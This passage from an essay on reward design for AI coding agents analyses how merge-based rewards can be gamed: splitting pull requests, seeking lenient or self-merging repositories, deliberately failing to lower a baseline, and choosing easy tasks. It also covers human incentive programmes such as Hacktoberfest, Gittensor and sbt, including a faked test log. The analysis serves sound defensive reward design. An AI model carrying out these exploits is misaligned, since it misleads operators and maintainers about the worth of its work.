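An operator can also try to remove the incentive. The table gives expected rewards for the 400-line feature under four rules, again assuming that the parts merge independently.

| Rule | One whole change | Four parts | One part, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every merge | 0.64 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 per issue, at its first merge | 0.64 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| 1 when the whole issue is complete | 0.64 | 0.316 | 0 |
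| 1 shared equally among linked pull requests | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Giving credit per issue stops the agent from collecting four rewards for one feature split into four pull requests. But if the credit comes with the first merge, the split gives the agent four chances to earn it and no reward for finishing the feature. An agent that writes its own issues can also split the issue instead of the pull request.

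Credit on completion removes the reward for stopping early. It favours splitting only when that makes the whole feature more likely to be merged. With four independent parts, each would need a merge probability above 89% to match the single change. The agent may therefore submit one oversized pull request even where four would be easier to review and undo, because the reward doesn't include those benefits. Reviewers only sometimes object to oversized changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes 3.3% of 92 rejections to excessive size, though 64.1% had no stated reason.

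Credit for completing an issue also comes late. Microsoft reports that 15.5% of the agent's merged pull requests in dotnet/runtime took two weeks or more. If each of four parts independently had the same risk of delay, the chance that at least one took that long would be 49%. Somebody also has to decide when the issue is complete, and closing it doesn't prove that it is, as the reopened Base64 issue showed.

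Sharing one credit among linked pull requests rewards the agent sooner and removes the fourfold gain. The difference between 0.75 and 0.64 remains, but it may not be causal. With equal shares, a one-line part gets as much credit as the hardest one, so an agent could submit three trivial parts and leave out the fourth. It could also avoid sharing credit by not linking its pull requests, so the operator has to group them using its own records.

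Capping the number of open pull requests is a cruder option. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a GitHub setting that does this for users without write access, with exemptions for trusted contributors. The cap keeps reviewers from getting too many pull requests at once, but an agent can still submit its four parts one after another.

For assigned tasks, completion credit has the fewest faults of these rules if the operator can test for completeness and wait for the result. To limit oversized changes, the operator can require separate, working commits inside each pull request and let maintainers ask for a large pull request to be split. The agent would then earn the same credit for the finished feature no matter how many pull requests the maintainers wanted.

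## Allowing for lenient and strict repositories

An agent rewarded only for finished issues gains nothing by splitting work, but it can still earn more reward by working in repositories whose maintainers accept more. A repository is lenient if its maintainers would be more likely than maintainers elsewhere to merge the same change. Nobody can observe leniency directly, because a fix for one codebase rarely fits another. An auditor can see only the repository's merge rate, which also depends on the tasks people assign there, the instructions and tests available to the agent, and who has permission to merge.

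### Seven repositories from one team

Microsoft counted the pull requests of Copilot's coding agent in seven repositories maintained by its .NET team, over the same ten months.

| Repository | Decided | Still open | Merge rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspire (cloud applications) | 1,107 | 23 | 64.8% | 62–68% |
| runtime | 788 | 90 | 67.9% | 65–71% |
| efcore (database queries) | 120 | 9 | 69.2% | 60–77% |
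| aspnetcore (web framework) | 212 | 42 | 71.2% | 65–77% |
| roslyn (compilers) | 221 | 42 | 74.7% | 69–80% |
| csharp-sdk (Model Context Protocol) | 176 | 6 | 77.3% | 71–83% |
| extensions (newer libraries) | 123 | 4 | 79.7% | 72–86% |

The intervals again use Wilson's method. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between aspire and extensions, but the order of the repositories between them is uncertain. If maintainers closed all 42 of roslyn's open pull requests without merging them, its rate would drop to 62.7%, below aspire's current rate.

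The age and size of the codebase don't explain the order well. Both aspire and csharp-sdk are recent projects, yet their rates are 12 points apart. The two smallest codebases have the highest rates, but roslyn comes third with 9.5 million lines.

Reviewers left 3.73 comments per 100 changed lines in runtime and 0.37 in csharp-sdk. This could mean that csharp-sdk's reviewers are more lenient, or that the work there is easier. Many of its changes implement a written specification, which leaves less to dispute, and its codebase is less than 1% as long as runtime's.

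Automatic closures can also make a repository look strict. A language model classified 112 of runtime's 253 closed pull requests as drafts that had expired after 30 days without activity. Without them, runtime's merge rate would be 79.1%, close to the rate for extensions. Some agents also close pull requests for inactivity. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that Devin had closed for this reason, 26 of them without any human comment. An auditor should remove automatic closures from every repository's record before comparing merge rates.

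### When preparation looks like leniency

In dotnet/runtime, the agent's merge rate was 38.1% before the first setup changes and 69% after them. At first, the agent had no build instructions and a firewall blocked the packages it needed, so it submitted code it couldn't compile or test. The team then opened the firewall and wrote build instructions. Microsoft says its standards did not change, yet the merge rate rose by 31 points, about twice the range of merge rates across the seven repositories.

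The size of the effect is uncertain. The first changes came in May 2025, when the agent opened only 24 pull requests, so the 38.1% must be 8 merges out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 59%. Over the following months, maintainers also learned which tasks suited the agent, and the underlying models improved. Instructions may not help everywhere. Farrag cites a study in which adding an instruction file for agents raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

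A reward designer should distinguish repositories that have high merge rates because they are well prepared for agents from those that have them because their reviewers are lenient. It is useful for agents to work where they can build and test their changes, and a reward that penalised every repository with a high merge rate would discourage them from doing so.

### Where an agent could expect more merges

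Data from Qi and colleagues suggest how much the choice of repository might affect merge rates. Maintainers merged 54% of Codex's 80 decided performance fixes in a programming-language project, but 95% of its 41 in an Android app. If those rates held, Codex could gain 0.41 merges per pull request by working on the app instead.

Popularity is a less reliable guide to how strict a repository is. Across all agents, the acceptance rate for performance fixes was 64% in the third of repositories with the fewest stars and 44% in the third with the most. But between those two groups, the rate fell from 61% to 42% for Copilot, hardly changed for Codex, and rose from 19% to 35% for Devin. Once the statistical model included the repository's earlier merge rate for agents, popularity no longer predicted the outcome.

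The amount of code doesn't explain much either. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, codebase size and age together account for only about 9% of the variation in rejection between repositories that remains after other adjustments. However, Farrag found that the odds of a review comment naming existing code outside the change are 35% higher when a repository has ten times as many code files. Reviewers of large projects may therefore expect more knowledge of the codebase, but Farrag didn't measure acceptance, and comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern.

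An agent may also gain by returning to repositories that have merged its work. Qi and colleagues report that repositories accepted 37% of an agent's pull requests when they had received none from it before, and 70% when they had already merged at least 20. Familiarity may not explain the difference, because lenient repositories also accumulate merges faster.

The strongest incentive comes from self-merging, where the person who submits the agent's pull request also merges it and so controls the agent's reward. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* reports that when the submitter and the merger are the same, the odds of a merge are 5,419 times higher for agents' pull requests and 219 times higher for people's. These ratios probably overstate the effect, because the study counts open pull requests, which have no merger yet, as unmerged.

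Some tools open pull requests through the user's own account. For these tools, Qi and colleagues found that the account that opened the pull request also merged it for 81% of Codex's merged performance fixes, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. Users completed 209 of the 306 self-merges within an hour, and 97% of these fast merges had no human comment. In one case, the owner of an audio library merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data to avoid recalculating it, but the code checked a field that it never set, so the data was still recalculated for decoded audio.

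In repositories that merged more than 91% of agents' other pull requests, 97% of Codex's merged fixes had no third-party review. An agent rewarded for merges would do best in repositories like these, where a merge gives the operator little information about quality.

### Assigned and roaming agents

An agent that is assigned to repositories, as Copilot's agent is in dotnet/runtime, can't choose lenient ones, so a higher average reward there doesn't teach it to seek them out. The same is true of easy tasks. The agent may still learn bad habits in a lenient repository, because if maintainers merge everything, careless work gets the same reward as careful work.

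When an agent can choose which repository to work in, training can reinforce that choice. If the same change has a 90% chance of being merged in one repository and a 60% chance in another, and each merge earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.30 higher in the more lenient repository.

### A repository baseline, step by step

An operator can subtract each repository's expected merge rate from the reward:

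1. Count the decided agent pull requests in the repository that closed before the new one opened. Suppose there are 10, and maintainers merged 9.
2. Choose a prior mean, the average merge rate in comparable repositories. Here it is 0.70.
3. Choose a prior weight, the number of decided pull requests that this average should count for. Here it is 20.
4. Combine them: (9 + 20 × 0.70) / (10 + 20) = 23/30, or 0.767.
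5. Subtract the result from the reward. A merge then scores +0.233 and a rejection −0.767.

Qi and colleagues also calculate a repository's merge rate from earlier decisions only. A version that included later decisions fitted the outcomes better, but it used information that nobody had when the pull request opened.

Small samples need this pull toward the average because they are often misleading. If maintainers at 100 repositories each merge 70% of an agent's pull requests in the long run, about 15 of the repositories will have at least nine merges in a given ten by chance, and will look more lenient than they are. A repository with one merge out of one would have a raw baseline of 1, so another merge there would earn nothing. With the prior, its baseline is 15/21, or 0.714. The prior matters less as the record grows, so 90 merges out of 100 give a baseline of 0.867.

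The right prior weight depends on how much true merge rates differ between repositories. If the prior mean is m and the standard deviation of those rates is s, a reasonable weight is m(1 − m)/s² − 1. A weight of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the weight should be about 4, and the estimate for 9 merges out of 10 rises to 0.843.

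Public repositories seem closer to the 20-point case. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* attributes 26% of the variation in rejection to differences between repositories, after adjusting for the agent, the change and some repository traits. At an average merge rate near 70%, that is a standard deviation of about 20 points. Not all of this variation is leniency, since the study couldn't observe merge permissions or unwritten review rules. It also found that the variance between repositories was 2.39 times as large for rejections of agents' pull requests as for people's, so an operator should estimate the baseline from agents' records rather than people's.

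### How a roaming agent could exploit the baseline

With accurate baselines, an agent that performs as expected averages zero in every repository, so it gains nothing by switching between them. But if the true merge rate in the example is 0.90, the baseline of 0.767 is too low, and the agent gains an average of 0.133 per pull request by working in that repository instead of one with an accurate baseline.

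This error shrinks as decisions accumulate, but an agent that moves between repositories can leave before that happens. Suppose ten lenient repositories have no earlier records, their maintainers merge 90% of the agent's work, and the operator updates the baseline after every decision. The agent's expected total reward is about 7.3 if it submits 100 pull requests to one repository and about 16.6 if it submits ten to each. The prior that limits the effect of small samples on the baseline therefore also rewards the agent for finding new lenient repositories.

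Old records cause a similar problem. At the time of the first setup changes in dotnet/runtime, 8 merges out of 21 pull requests would have given a baseline of 0.537. The merge rate afterwards was 69%, so each pull request would at first have earned an average reward of 0.153. A roaming agent could exploit this by looking for repositories that had just improved their setup.

An agent can also beat a repository's baseline by choosing easier tasks. In dotnet/runtime, subtracting the overall merge rate of 67.9% would leave an average reward of +0.17 for cleanup and −0.13 for performance work. A repository may have a low baseline because people assign hard tasks there, so an agent could gain reward by submitting easy ones. Preventing this requires a baseline that accounts for the task as well as the repository.

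If the record includes the agent's own pull requests, the agent can lower the baseline on purpose. In the example, ten deliberate failures would reduce the baseline from 0.767 to 0.575. The agent would lose about 6.7 in reward, but could recover it over about 50 later pull requests at a 90% merge rate. The operator can prevent this by calculating the baseline only from other agents' pull requests.

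### Comparing the remedies

Suppose 60% of an agent's changes are sound. Maintainers of a strict repository merge exactly those. Maintainers of a lenient one also merge three quarters of the unsound changes, so its merge rate is 90%. Half of the merges in the lenient repository are self-merges, while the strict one has no self-merges.

| Rule | Lenient | Strict | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
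| 1 for every merge | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes, to the lenient repository |
| Fixed quota for each repository | 0.90 | 0.60 | No, the quota prevents it |
| No credit for self-merges | 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes, to the strict repository |
| Merge credit × share found sound in a sample | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| Accurate repository baseline | 0 | 0 | No |

Fixed quotas don't require anyone to estimate leniency. The operator decides how many pull requests the agent will submit to each repository, and the agent can't change the mix. The agent can still choose easy tasks within a repository, and it may submit poor work to fill a quota. The operator should therefore let it leave part of a quota unused, but not transfer the unused part to another repository.

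Excluding self-merges removes the least independent decisions. Peralta and colleagues similarly excluded 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests because no person had commented on them. But a pull request without comments may still have been reviewed. Twelve of the agent's merged pull requests in dotnet/runtime had no comments, and Microsoft says a reviewer had approved each one.

Comparing the account that opened a pull request with the one that merged it is also an unreliable test of whether the merge was independent. Copilot and Devin open pull requests through bot accounts, so a merge by the person who launched the agent can look independent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* could identify that person for only 80% of agents' pull requests, but an operator can usually identify them from its own logs. When a user merges or closes their own agent's pull request, the operator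 should exclude either outcome from the reward. If it excluded only merges, the agent would lose reward when its user rejected a change but gain none when the user accepted one.

For independent review, the operator gives a random sample of merged changes to reviewers who don't know which repository they came from. In the lenient repository, two thirds of the merged changes are sound, so each merge earns two thirds of the usual credit. The agent then has no reason to prefer either repository.

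Reviewing samples is slow. Microsoft estimates that careful review of a complex pull request takes 30 to 60 minutes, so reviewing 100 would take 50 to 100 hours. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers find 13 of 20 merged changes sound, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 43% to 82%, so this estimate should be pulled toward the average too.

A language model could help choose which changes people should check. Qi and colleagues showed a model 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without seeing the outcomes, the model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. But agreement with maintainers doesn't prove that a fix works, so reviewers should still run the code.

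Fixed quotas are the safest starting point for a roaming agent because they don't depend on an estimate that the agent can exploit. Sampled review can then detect repositories where merges are no longer good evidence of sound work. A baseline is better suited to an assigned agent because it makes training less noisy, and an error in it can't draw the agent to another repository.

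## What people did when they were paid for merged pull requests

Several programmes have offered people T-shirts, cryptocurrency or leaderboard points for contributing to open-source projects, and contributors have long been free to submit pull requests wherever they would count. No published evidence shows a trained agent seeking out lenient repositories. The programmes are evidence about incentives rather than trained models, because people can plan around the rules and may also care about their reputation or want to help.

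### A T-shirt for four pull requests

The cloud-hosting company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an annual event that encourages people to contribute to open-source projects. In 2020, anyone who made four qualifying pull requests in October could get a free T-shirt.

The original Hacktoberfest rule did not require a merge. Domenic Denicola, a maintainer of the HTML standard, explained at the time that maintainers had seven days to tag a pull request as spam, and that untagged ones could still count. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a later account featuring the event's leader, Phoebe Quincy, describes the offer as a shirt for four accepted pull requests, but it also lists acceptance by a maintainer among the rules that DigitalOcean added in response to the spam. The start of the event is therefore evidence about rewarding submissions rather than merges.

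A popular YouTube video showed people how to make low-effort pull requests, and many did. Denicola and his colleagues closed 11 spam pull requests in a single repository in one day, and each pull request notified the 485 people watching the repository. One added the heading "Great Work" to the project's README, the file that introduces it to visitors. *Hacktoberfest Spam* (Pal, 2020) describes a pull request that changed "this book" to "the book". The same person had replaced "this" with "the" in the README files of several other projects.

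Contributors lost almost nothing when a pull request was rejected. Suppose a trivial edit takes two minutes and maintainers tag 80% of such edits in time to disqualify them. A contributor then needs 20 edits on average to get four that count, so earning the shirt takes 40 minutes. If maintainers spend three minutes on each edit, they lose an hour. Denicola expected spammers to keep going until they found projects where nobody applied the tag, much as a coding agent might look for a lenient repository. According to Quincy, some people went further and created fake repositories where they approved their friends' pull requests.

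### The change of rules in the first week

DigitalOcean tightened the rules at noon UTC on 3 October but still counted valid pull requests submitted before then. The event's co-sponsor, DEV (2020), explained that projects now had to opt in by adding a "hacktoberfest" topic to their repository. A pull request in one of these projects counted if a maintainer merged it, approved it or labelled it as accepted, so it could count without being merged. The label was also enough in projects that hadn't opted in.

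In 2021, DigitalOcean began banning people who submitted several spam pull requests, added a tool for reporting abuse, and put less emphasis on the T-shirt. Participants had 294,451 pull requests accepted that year. Participation was lower than in 2020, but *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* says maintainers reported better contributions. In 2022, 146,891 people made 335,000 contributions, or about 2.3 each.

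The improvement is plausible, but the evidence comes from the organiser, DigitalOcean, which wanted to restore the event's reputation. Its account includes no comparison of spam rates or change sizes before and after the new rules. DigitalOcean also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from maintainer approval and how much from opt-in, bans or the shirt's lower profile.

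Maintainer approval should stop edits that nobody wants, but it doesn't remove the incentive to choose easy ones. Every accepted pull request still counted the same, so someone who only wanted the shirt had no reason to attempt anything harder or to make a fifth pull request. Approval also does little to stop people using fake repositories, since a friend who controls one can opt in and accept everything.

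The tea.xyz project, which promised cryptocurrency to open-source contributors, created an even stronger incentive to make a tiny change. Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that tea.xyz asked users to prove their access to a project by merging a file containing their cryptocurrency wallet address. People with no previous connection to the publishing software Ghost then submitted such files to it. According to DevClass, merging one would have made the contributor's wallet a "code owner" of Ghost. Paying by the number of lines or judging the quality of the code would have missed the problem, which was that the file would have benefited only the contributor.

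### Gittensor's early scoring rules

Gittensor pays cryptocurrency for merged pull requests. It is part of Bittensor, a network that distributes its own digital currency to specialised projects. Gittensor calls its contributors miners because they earn the currency by writing code. In *sbt and the miners of the wild west*, eed3si9n (2026), a volunteer maintainer of the Scala programming language's build tool, sbt, reports that Gittensor advertised a monthly reward pool of $116,000. The maintainer couldn't verify the pool but assumed a payment of around $100 per pull request.

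Some of Gittensor's early rules appear in commit notes in a December 2025 pull request by langverse2023 (2025). One note describes a flaw in the code meant to give no credit for spelling corrections. The code recognised the old and new lines as a pair but counted the new line anyway. Another flaw affected the extra credit for resolving issues. Gittensor checked for invalid issues, including those that contributors had created themselves, but then calculated the reward from the unchecked list.

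The notes describe repairs to both flaws but don't show how many contributors had exploited them. Gittensor later required an issue to be closed within a day of the merge and limited the extra credit to two issues per pull request. It also added a multiplier based on the share of a contributor's attempted pull requests that were merged.

Another change cut the credit for test files from 25% to 10% of the usual score. This reduces the incentive to pad a change with tests, but also the reward for writing useful ones. Under the 10% rule, someone who writes 200 lines of tests for a 100-line fix gets little credit for two thirds of the lines, even though maintainers may need those tests before they can trust the fix.

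The pull request that contains these notes is an example of competition for credit. It proposed a better way to detect comments, so that comments would earn nothing. Another contributor accused its author, langverse2023, of stealing their work and threatened to report it. The author replied that the technical approach was different, and a maintainer closed the pull request on 31 December without merging it.

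### Density and size in the January formula

By January 2026, Gittensor was using a formula that measured the structure of the code. As eed3si9n quotes it, the base score for a pull request was

base score = 30 · min(T/L, 3) + 30 · min(T/2,000, 1)

T is the token score, which Gittensor calculated by analysing the code's syntax, and L is the total number of lines. The first term contributed up to 90 points for density, the token score per line, and the second contributed up to 30 for the total amount of code. A change consisting only of comments earned nothing.

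Suppose each line contributes 2 to the token score. The density is then the same whatever the size.

| Lines in one pull request | Density points | Size points | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| 100 | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

A 100-line change earns only 4% more than a 10-line one, and a 1,000-line change only 49% more. Beyond that, extra lines earn nothing, and padding can lower the score. If someone adds ten lines with no token score to the 10-line change, and L includes them, the density falls from 2 to 1 and the base score from 60.3 to 30.3.

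In *shutting down the goldmine*, eed3si9n (2026) wrote in April that Gittensor paid by the size of the pull request, "so the bigger the better". The January formula supports this only in part. At a fixed density, a larger change earned more until it reached the limit. For sparse code with a density of 0.5, the score rose from about 15 for a very short change to 45 at 4,000 lines. But the formula gave someone fixing an ordinary bug little reason to turn ten dense lines into 100. The rules may have changed by April, or contributors may have believed that size paid more than it did.

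The formula rewarded splitting changes much more than size. In the example, one 1,000-line pull request earns 90 points, but the same code split into ten 100-line pull requests earns 630 if maintainers merge them all. Splitting would have a higher expected base score as long as each part's chance of being merged was more than a seventh of the whole change's chance.

Paying less for each additional line can have the same effect. Suppose an operator pays lines^0.75 for a change to one file. A 100-line change earns 31.6, while two 50-line changes earn 37.6 together, or 19% more. The effect is larger if the operator averages the scores of the files in a pull request. Changing 100 lines in each of four files then earns 31.6 as one pull request, but 126.5 as four single-file pull requests. Splitting the first change raises the expected reward if each half has more than 84% of the whole's chance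 of merging. For the four-file change, the threshold is 25%. A designer can check a real formula the same way as this invented one, by comparing the score for one change with the total for the same lines split between pull requests.

### Did the penalties offset the gain?

Gittensor multiplied the base score by several other factors, including a weight for the repository, extra credit for issues and a penalty for having too many open pull requests. It also applied a time factor and a separate deduction called collateral. Nobody can calculate the exact payment for a split change without the values of all these terms. The penalties that contributors and maintainers describe mostly concern pull requests that fail or wait, so they would have little effect on a change split into ten parts that merge quickly.

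The credibility multiplier is the easiest to analyse. Assume that it equals the share of attempts that end in a merge and that every pull request has the same base score. Someone with m merges in n attempts then has a total score proportional to

m × m/n = m²/n

The first m counts the merges and m/n is the multiplier. Another attempt with merge probability p raises the expected total if

p > m² / [n(2m + 1)]

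Under Gittensor's multiplier, someone with 40 merges in 50 attempts gains on average from another attempt if its chance of merging is above 39.5%. If the reward were the merge rate alone, that chance would have to be above 80%. The multiplier therefore still discourages hopeless attempts, but it discourages fewer difficult ones.

Gittensor later added a stricter condition for payment, a merge ratio of at least 80%, according to TAO Daily's *What Two Ventura Labs Subnets Reveal About Where Bittensor Is Heading*. TAO Daily writes enthusiastically about the Bittensor network, so its claims about quality need independent support. Under this cutoff, a contributor with 40 of 50 pull requests merged would stop qualifying after one more rejection, which would lower their ratio to 78.4%. They would then need four merges in a row to qualify again.

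This makes hard tasks risky. In the earlier example, an easy task merges with probability 0.80 and a hard one with 0.64. Someone who attempts 20 easy tasks has a 63% chance of getting at least 16 merged, the number needed to reach 80%. With 20 hard tasks, the chance is only 10%. A contributor near the cutoff would do better to choose easy tasks, even if the formula paid more for each hard one.

According to TAO Daily, Gittensor also reduced the number of eligible repositories from roughly 4,000 to 10 and let each set its own reward rules. Some can give the whole reward to the most recent merged pull request, which suits projects where each new change must beat a benchmark. Maintainers can also receive a share, which pays them for reviewing but may give them a reason to accept more pull requests if their share depends on merges.

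### The sbt experiment

Gittensor added sbt to its list, and pull requests from strangers began to arrive in January 2026. Contributors could work on any issue. According to GitHub, 145 pull requests were opened, 132 were merged and 194 issues were closed between 25 December and 25 January. These figures include some work by sbt's maintainer, eed3si9n, who still called it the project's most active month in more than ten years. eed3si9n had also closed some inactive issues, partly in response to the new interest.

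Much of the work was useful, and some of it was hard. One contributor solved the last part of a console feature that the maintainer had been stuck on. Others fixed an unreliable test, added a way to lock a project's dependency versions, and provided a feature the Scala 3 team had requested. Experienced contributors handled both easy and complex issues, including some that had been neglected for years. Less experienced ones needed several rounds of review to fix easy issues and often struggled with complex ones.

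This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that payment for merges attracts only trivial work. Gittensor gave no credit for comment-only changes and extra credit for resolving issues, which may have discouraged trivial work. It also had paid contributors who could do the harder work. eed3si9n suspected that most of the contributors, good and bad, used AI tools. If so, the payment influenced the people directing those tools but didn't train the tools.

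By April, the problems outweighed the benefits for the maintainer, eed3si9n. One contributor submitted a pull request with a clear description, a short code change and a test, and claimed that it restored a missing warning in sbt's client. After leaving it for a day or two, eed3si9n found that the original problem no longer occurred in the current version, so any plausible code could have appeared to fix it. eed3si9n thought the change could easily have been merged.

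Another contributor claimed to have fixed a countdown that ran twice. When the maintainer asked whether they had tested the fix manually, the contributor attached a log and the Python script that had produced it. The script printed lines that looked like sbt's output without running sbt. The maintainer couldn't tell whether this was deliberate deception or a serious misunderstanding of what a test is.

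Both contributors tried to make an unverified fix look acceptable, rather than splitting up a change or choosing an obviously trivial edit. This may be easier than doing the work when a reviewer has limited time. The sbt guide already told contributors to reproduce a problem before changing the code. An operator could enforce that rule by checking that a test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. A reward for opening a pull request, or even for merging it, doesn't provide that check.

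Gittensor's limit on open pull requests reduced the number waiting at once, but it also gave contributors a reason to press for faster reviews. Contributors could have ten open at a time, so someone at the limit couldn't submit another until a maintainer decided on one. Ten places allow an average of two new pull requests a day if each decision takes five days, and ten a day if it takes one. Contributors could therefore earn more by getting faster reviews, and eed3si9n describes constant requests for them.

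The maintainer also worried that contributors would use poor workarounds because they wouldn't have to maintain the code, and that they had little incentive to submit the smallest necessary fix or tidy up afterwards. That concern is about changes becoming too large. The posts don't include the distribution of change sizes, so we can't tell whether overly large or overly small changes were more common. They also don't mention anyone splitting one change to earn several payments, although the January formula gave contributors an incentive to do so.

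When eed3si9n closed bad pull requests and blocked the people who submitted them, they apologized and tried to negotiate, which took more of the maintainer's time. In April 2026, eed3si9n removed sbt from Gittensor, citing the risk of burnout and of somebody inserting malicious code into a widely used tool. The maintainer was still grateful for many of the contributions and said hundreds of neglected issues had been fixed or closed.

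An operator watching only the ratio of merged to opened pull requests would have seen almost no change between the maintainer's cautious welcome and the project's withdrawal. Between 18 March and 18 April, people opened 140 pull requests in sbt and maintainers merged 126, a ratio of 90%, compared with 91% in the first period. This isn't a true merge rate, because some changes may have been opened before the month in which they were merged. The figures also cover everyone who contributed.

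Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) describes a GitHub setting that now lets projects accept pull requests only from collaborators. This would have blocked the bad submissions to sbt, but also the strangers who fixed its old issues.

### Points for difficulty and quality

GirlScript Summer of Code, a programme in which people earn leaderboard points for open-source contributions, takes a different approach. Under the rules published by GSSoC, project administrators and mentors label each pull request before merging it. Its score is

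min(175, 50 + difficulty × quality + type bonuses)

Every approved pull request earns a base of 50 points. A beginner-level change adds 20 points and an advanced one adds 55. A label for clean code multiplies these difficulty points by 1.2, and they stay the same if the change has no quality label. Fixing a bug and adding tests each earn another 10 points. A contributor's first merged pull request earns a one-time bonus of 25 points, which the examples below leave out.

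| Work submitted | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One beginner change | 50 + 20 | 70 |
| One advanced change | 50 + 55 | 105 |
| Advanced bug fix with its tests | 50 + 55 + 10 + 10 | 125 |
| The same fix, with tests in a second, beginner-level pull request | 115 + 80 | 195 |

An advanced change earns 2.75 times as many difficulty points as a beginner one, but only 1.5 times as many points in total once the base points for each merged pull request are added. If an advanced change takes more than 1.5 times as long as a beginner one, the contributor earns more points per hour from beginner changes. Two spelling corrections earn 140 points, while a substantial new feature earns 105 without bonuses. Contributors also earn extra base points by submitting tests separately from the code they cover.

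The rules prevent some score inflation. If a pull request has two difficulty labels or two quality multipliers, the lower one counts, so adding "advanced" to a change already labelled "beginner" doesn't increase its score. An "exceptional" label needs a written justification of more than 30 characters, or the multiplier falls back to 1. However, type bonuses add up, and the lowest-label rule doesn't help when a mentor gives an easy change a single label that is too high.

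GSSoC tells mentors to judge a change by the thought it requires, not by the time spent writing it or the difficulty of finding the problem. Its guidance excludes routine bug fixes from the advanced level even if the bugs were hard to find. This discourages people from claiming extra points for slow work, but it could undervalue a short fix for an elusive bug, like the regular-expression repair in dotnet/runtime.

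The programme also separates merging from scoring. A mentor can merge a useful change but withhold the approval label if it doesn't meet the programme's standards, so maintainers don't have to reject a small improvement to stop it earning points. The published rules don't include scores or times for actual contributions, so we can't tell whether the labels led participants to choose harder work or whether they collected the base 50 points as often as they could.

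## Normalising the reward by task difficulty

GirlScript Summer of Code gives more points for a change that a mentor has labelled advanced. Difficulty normalisation similarly adjusts a coding agent's merge reward by an estimate of how hard the task was. A natural estimate is the reference merge probability, the chance that a stated reference agent or contributor would get the task merged. Normalisation can remove the advantage of easy tasks, but it can also reward hard work that nobody needs, and it doesn't stop an agent from picking tasks that are easier than estimated.

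### Estimating difficulty before the agent starts

The difficulty estimate has to come from information that exists before the agent acts. The size of the submitted change doesn't qualify, because the agent decides how many lines to write. If the operator multiplies the merge reward by the number of lines, an agent that stretches a 10-line fix to 40 lines gets four times the reward for the same repair. Its expected reward would still be higher if the extra lines cut its merge probability from 0.80 to 0.25.

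| Estimate | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | How much work a skilled person would need | Long tasks can be routine |
| Task price | What a client would pay | Mixes difficulty with value and urgency |
| Maintainer label | An expert's judgement of the issue | People disagree, and may inflate it |
| Reference agent's success | Difficulty for a similar system | Needs many runs and goes out of date |
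| Item response model | Difficulty on one scale for many agents | Needs several agents to attempt the same tasks |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and compares models by the task length at which they succeed half the time. Human time gives proper credit for a short fix to an elusive bug, but also for tedious work. In dotnet/runtime, the same engineer estimated that both the one-line regular-expression fix and the 112-file cleanup would have taken him hours. METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current set.

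OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) consists of paid freelance jobs, so each task has a price. A client may pay more for a simple fix needed today than for a difficult one that can wait, so price is a better guide to value than to difficulty. The prices are also what people charged, so they don't fall when agents become good at a kind of work.

Running a reference agent measures a task's difficulty more directly, but a single run provides little information. To estimate a success probability of 0.25 to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 72 runs. The operator would also have to score these runs with tests rather than merges, since no maintainer will review 72 versions of a fix.

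Item response models, which come from educational testing, reduce the number of runs by combining results from many agents and tasks. In the simplest version, the chance that an agent succeeds is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. The analyst fits both sets of numbers together from a table of which agents solved which tasks, so an agent doesn't look weak merely because it attempted harder ones. Human time and this kind of difficulty are related. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, cite a finding that β rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time.

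Such tables are sparse even for benchmarks. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) had results from fewer agents for the larger versions of SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues, than for the two smaller versions that most developers report. An ordinary issue in a live project may get only one attempt from one agent, so the operator has to predict β from the task itself.

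Ge and colleagues tested such predictions on issues that their model had not seen. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss scores 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, the results were:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate only | 0.718 |
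| Issue text | 0.786 |
| Issue text, repository, tests and reference solution | 0.845 |
| Actual results on the same tasks | 0.945 |

A new issue has no reference solution and often no tests, so accuracy will probably be closer to the second row than the third. Predictions also tend to be less accurate on new kinds of task. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder one, the best AUC was 0.696.

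The issue text can leave out most of what makes a task difficult. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal benchmark whose median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in two public benchmarks. Its median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public ones. One task description is a short complaint that a job reported failure even though its later attempts had succeeded. The cause was a bug in the tool that translated the code for an older version of JavaScript, and the logs contained unrelated warnings that suggested other causes. A model that read only the complaint could easily have rated the task as simple.

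AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged but doubles any reward that the operator divides by that probability. The operator should therefore check calibration too. Among issues with a predicted merge probability of 25%, the reference agent should get about a quarter merged.

### Subtracting or dividing
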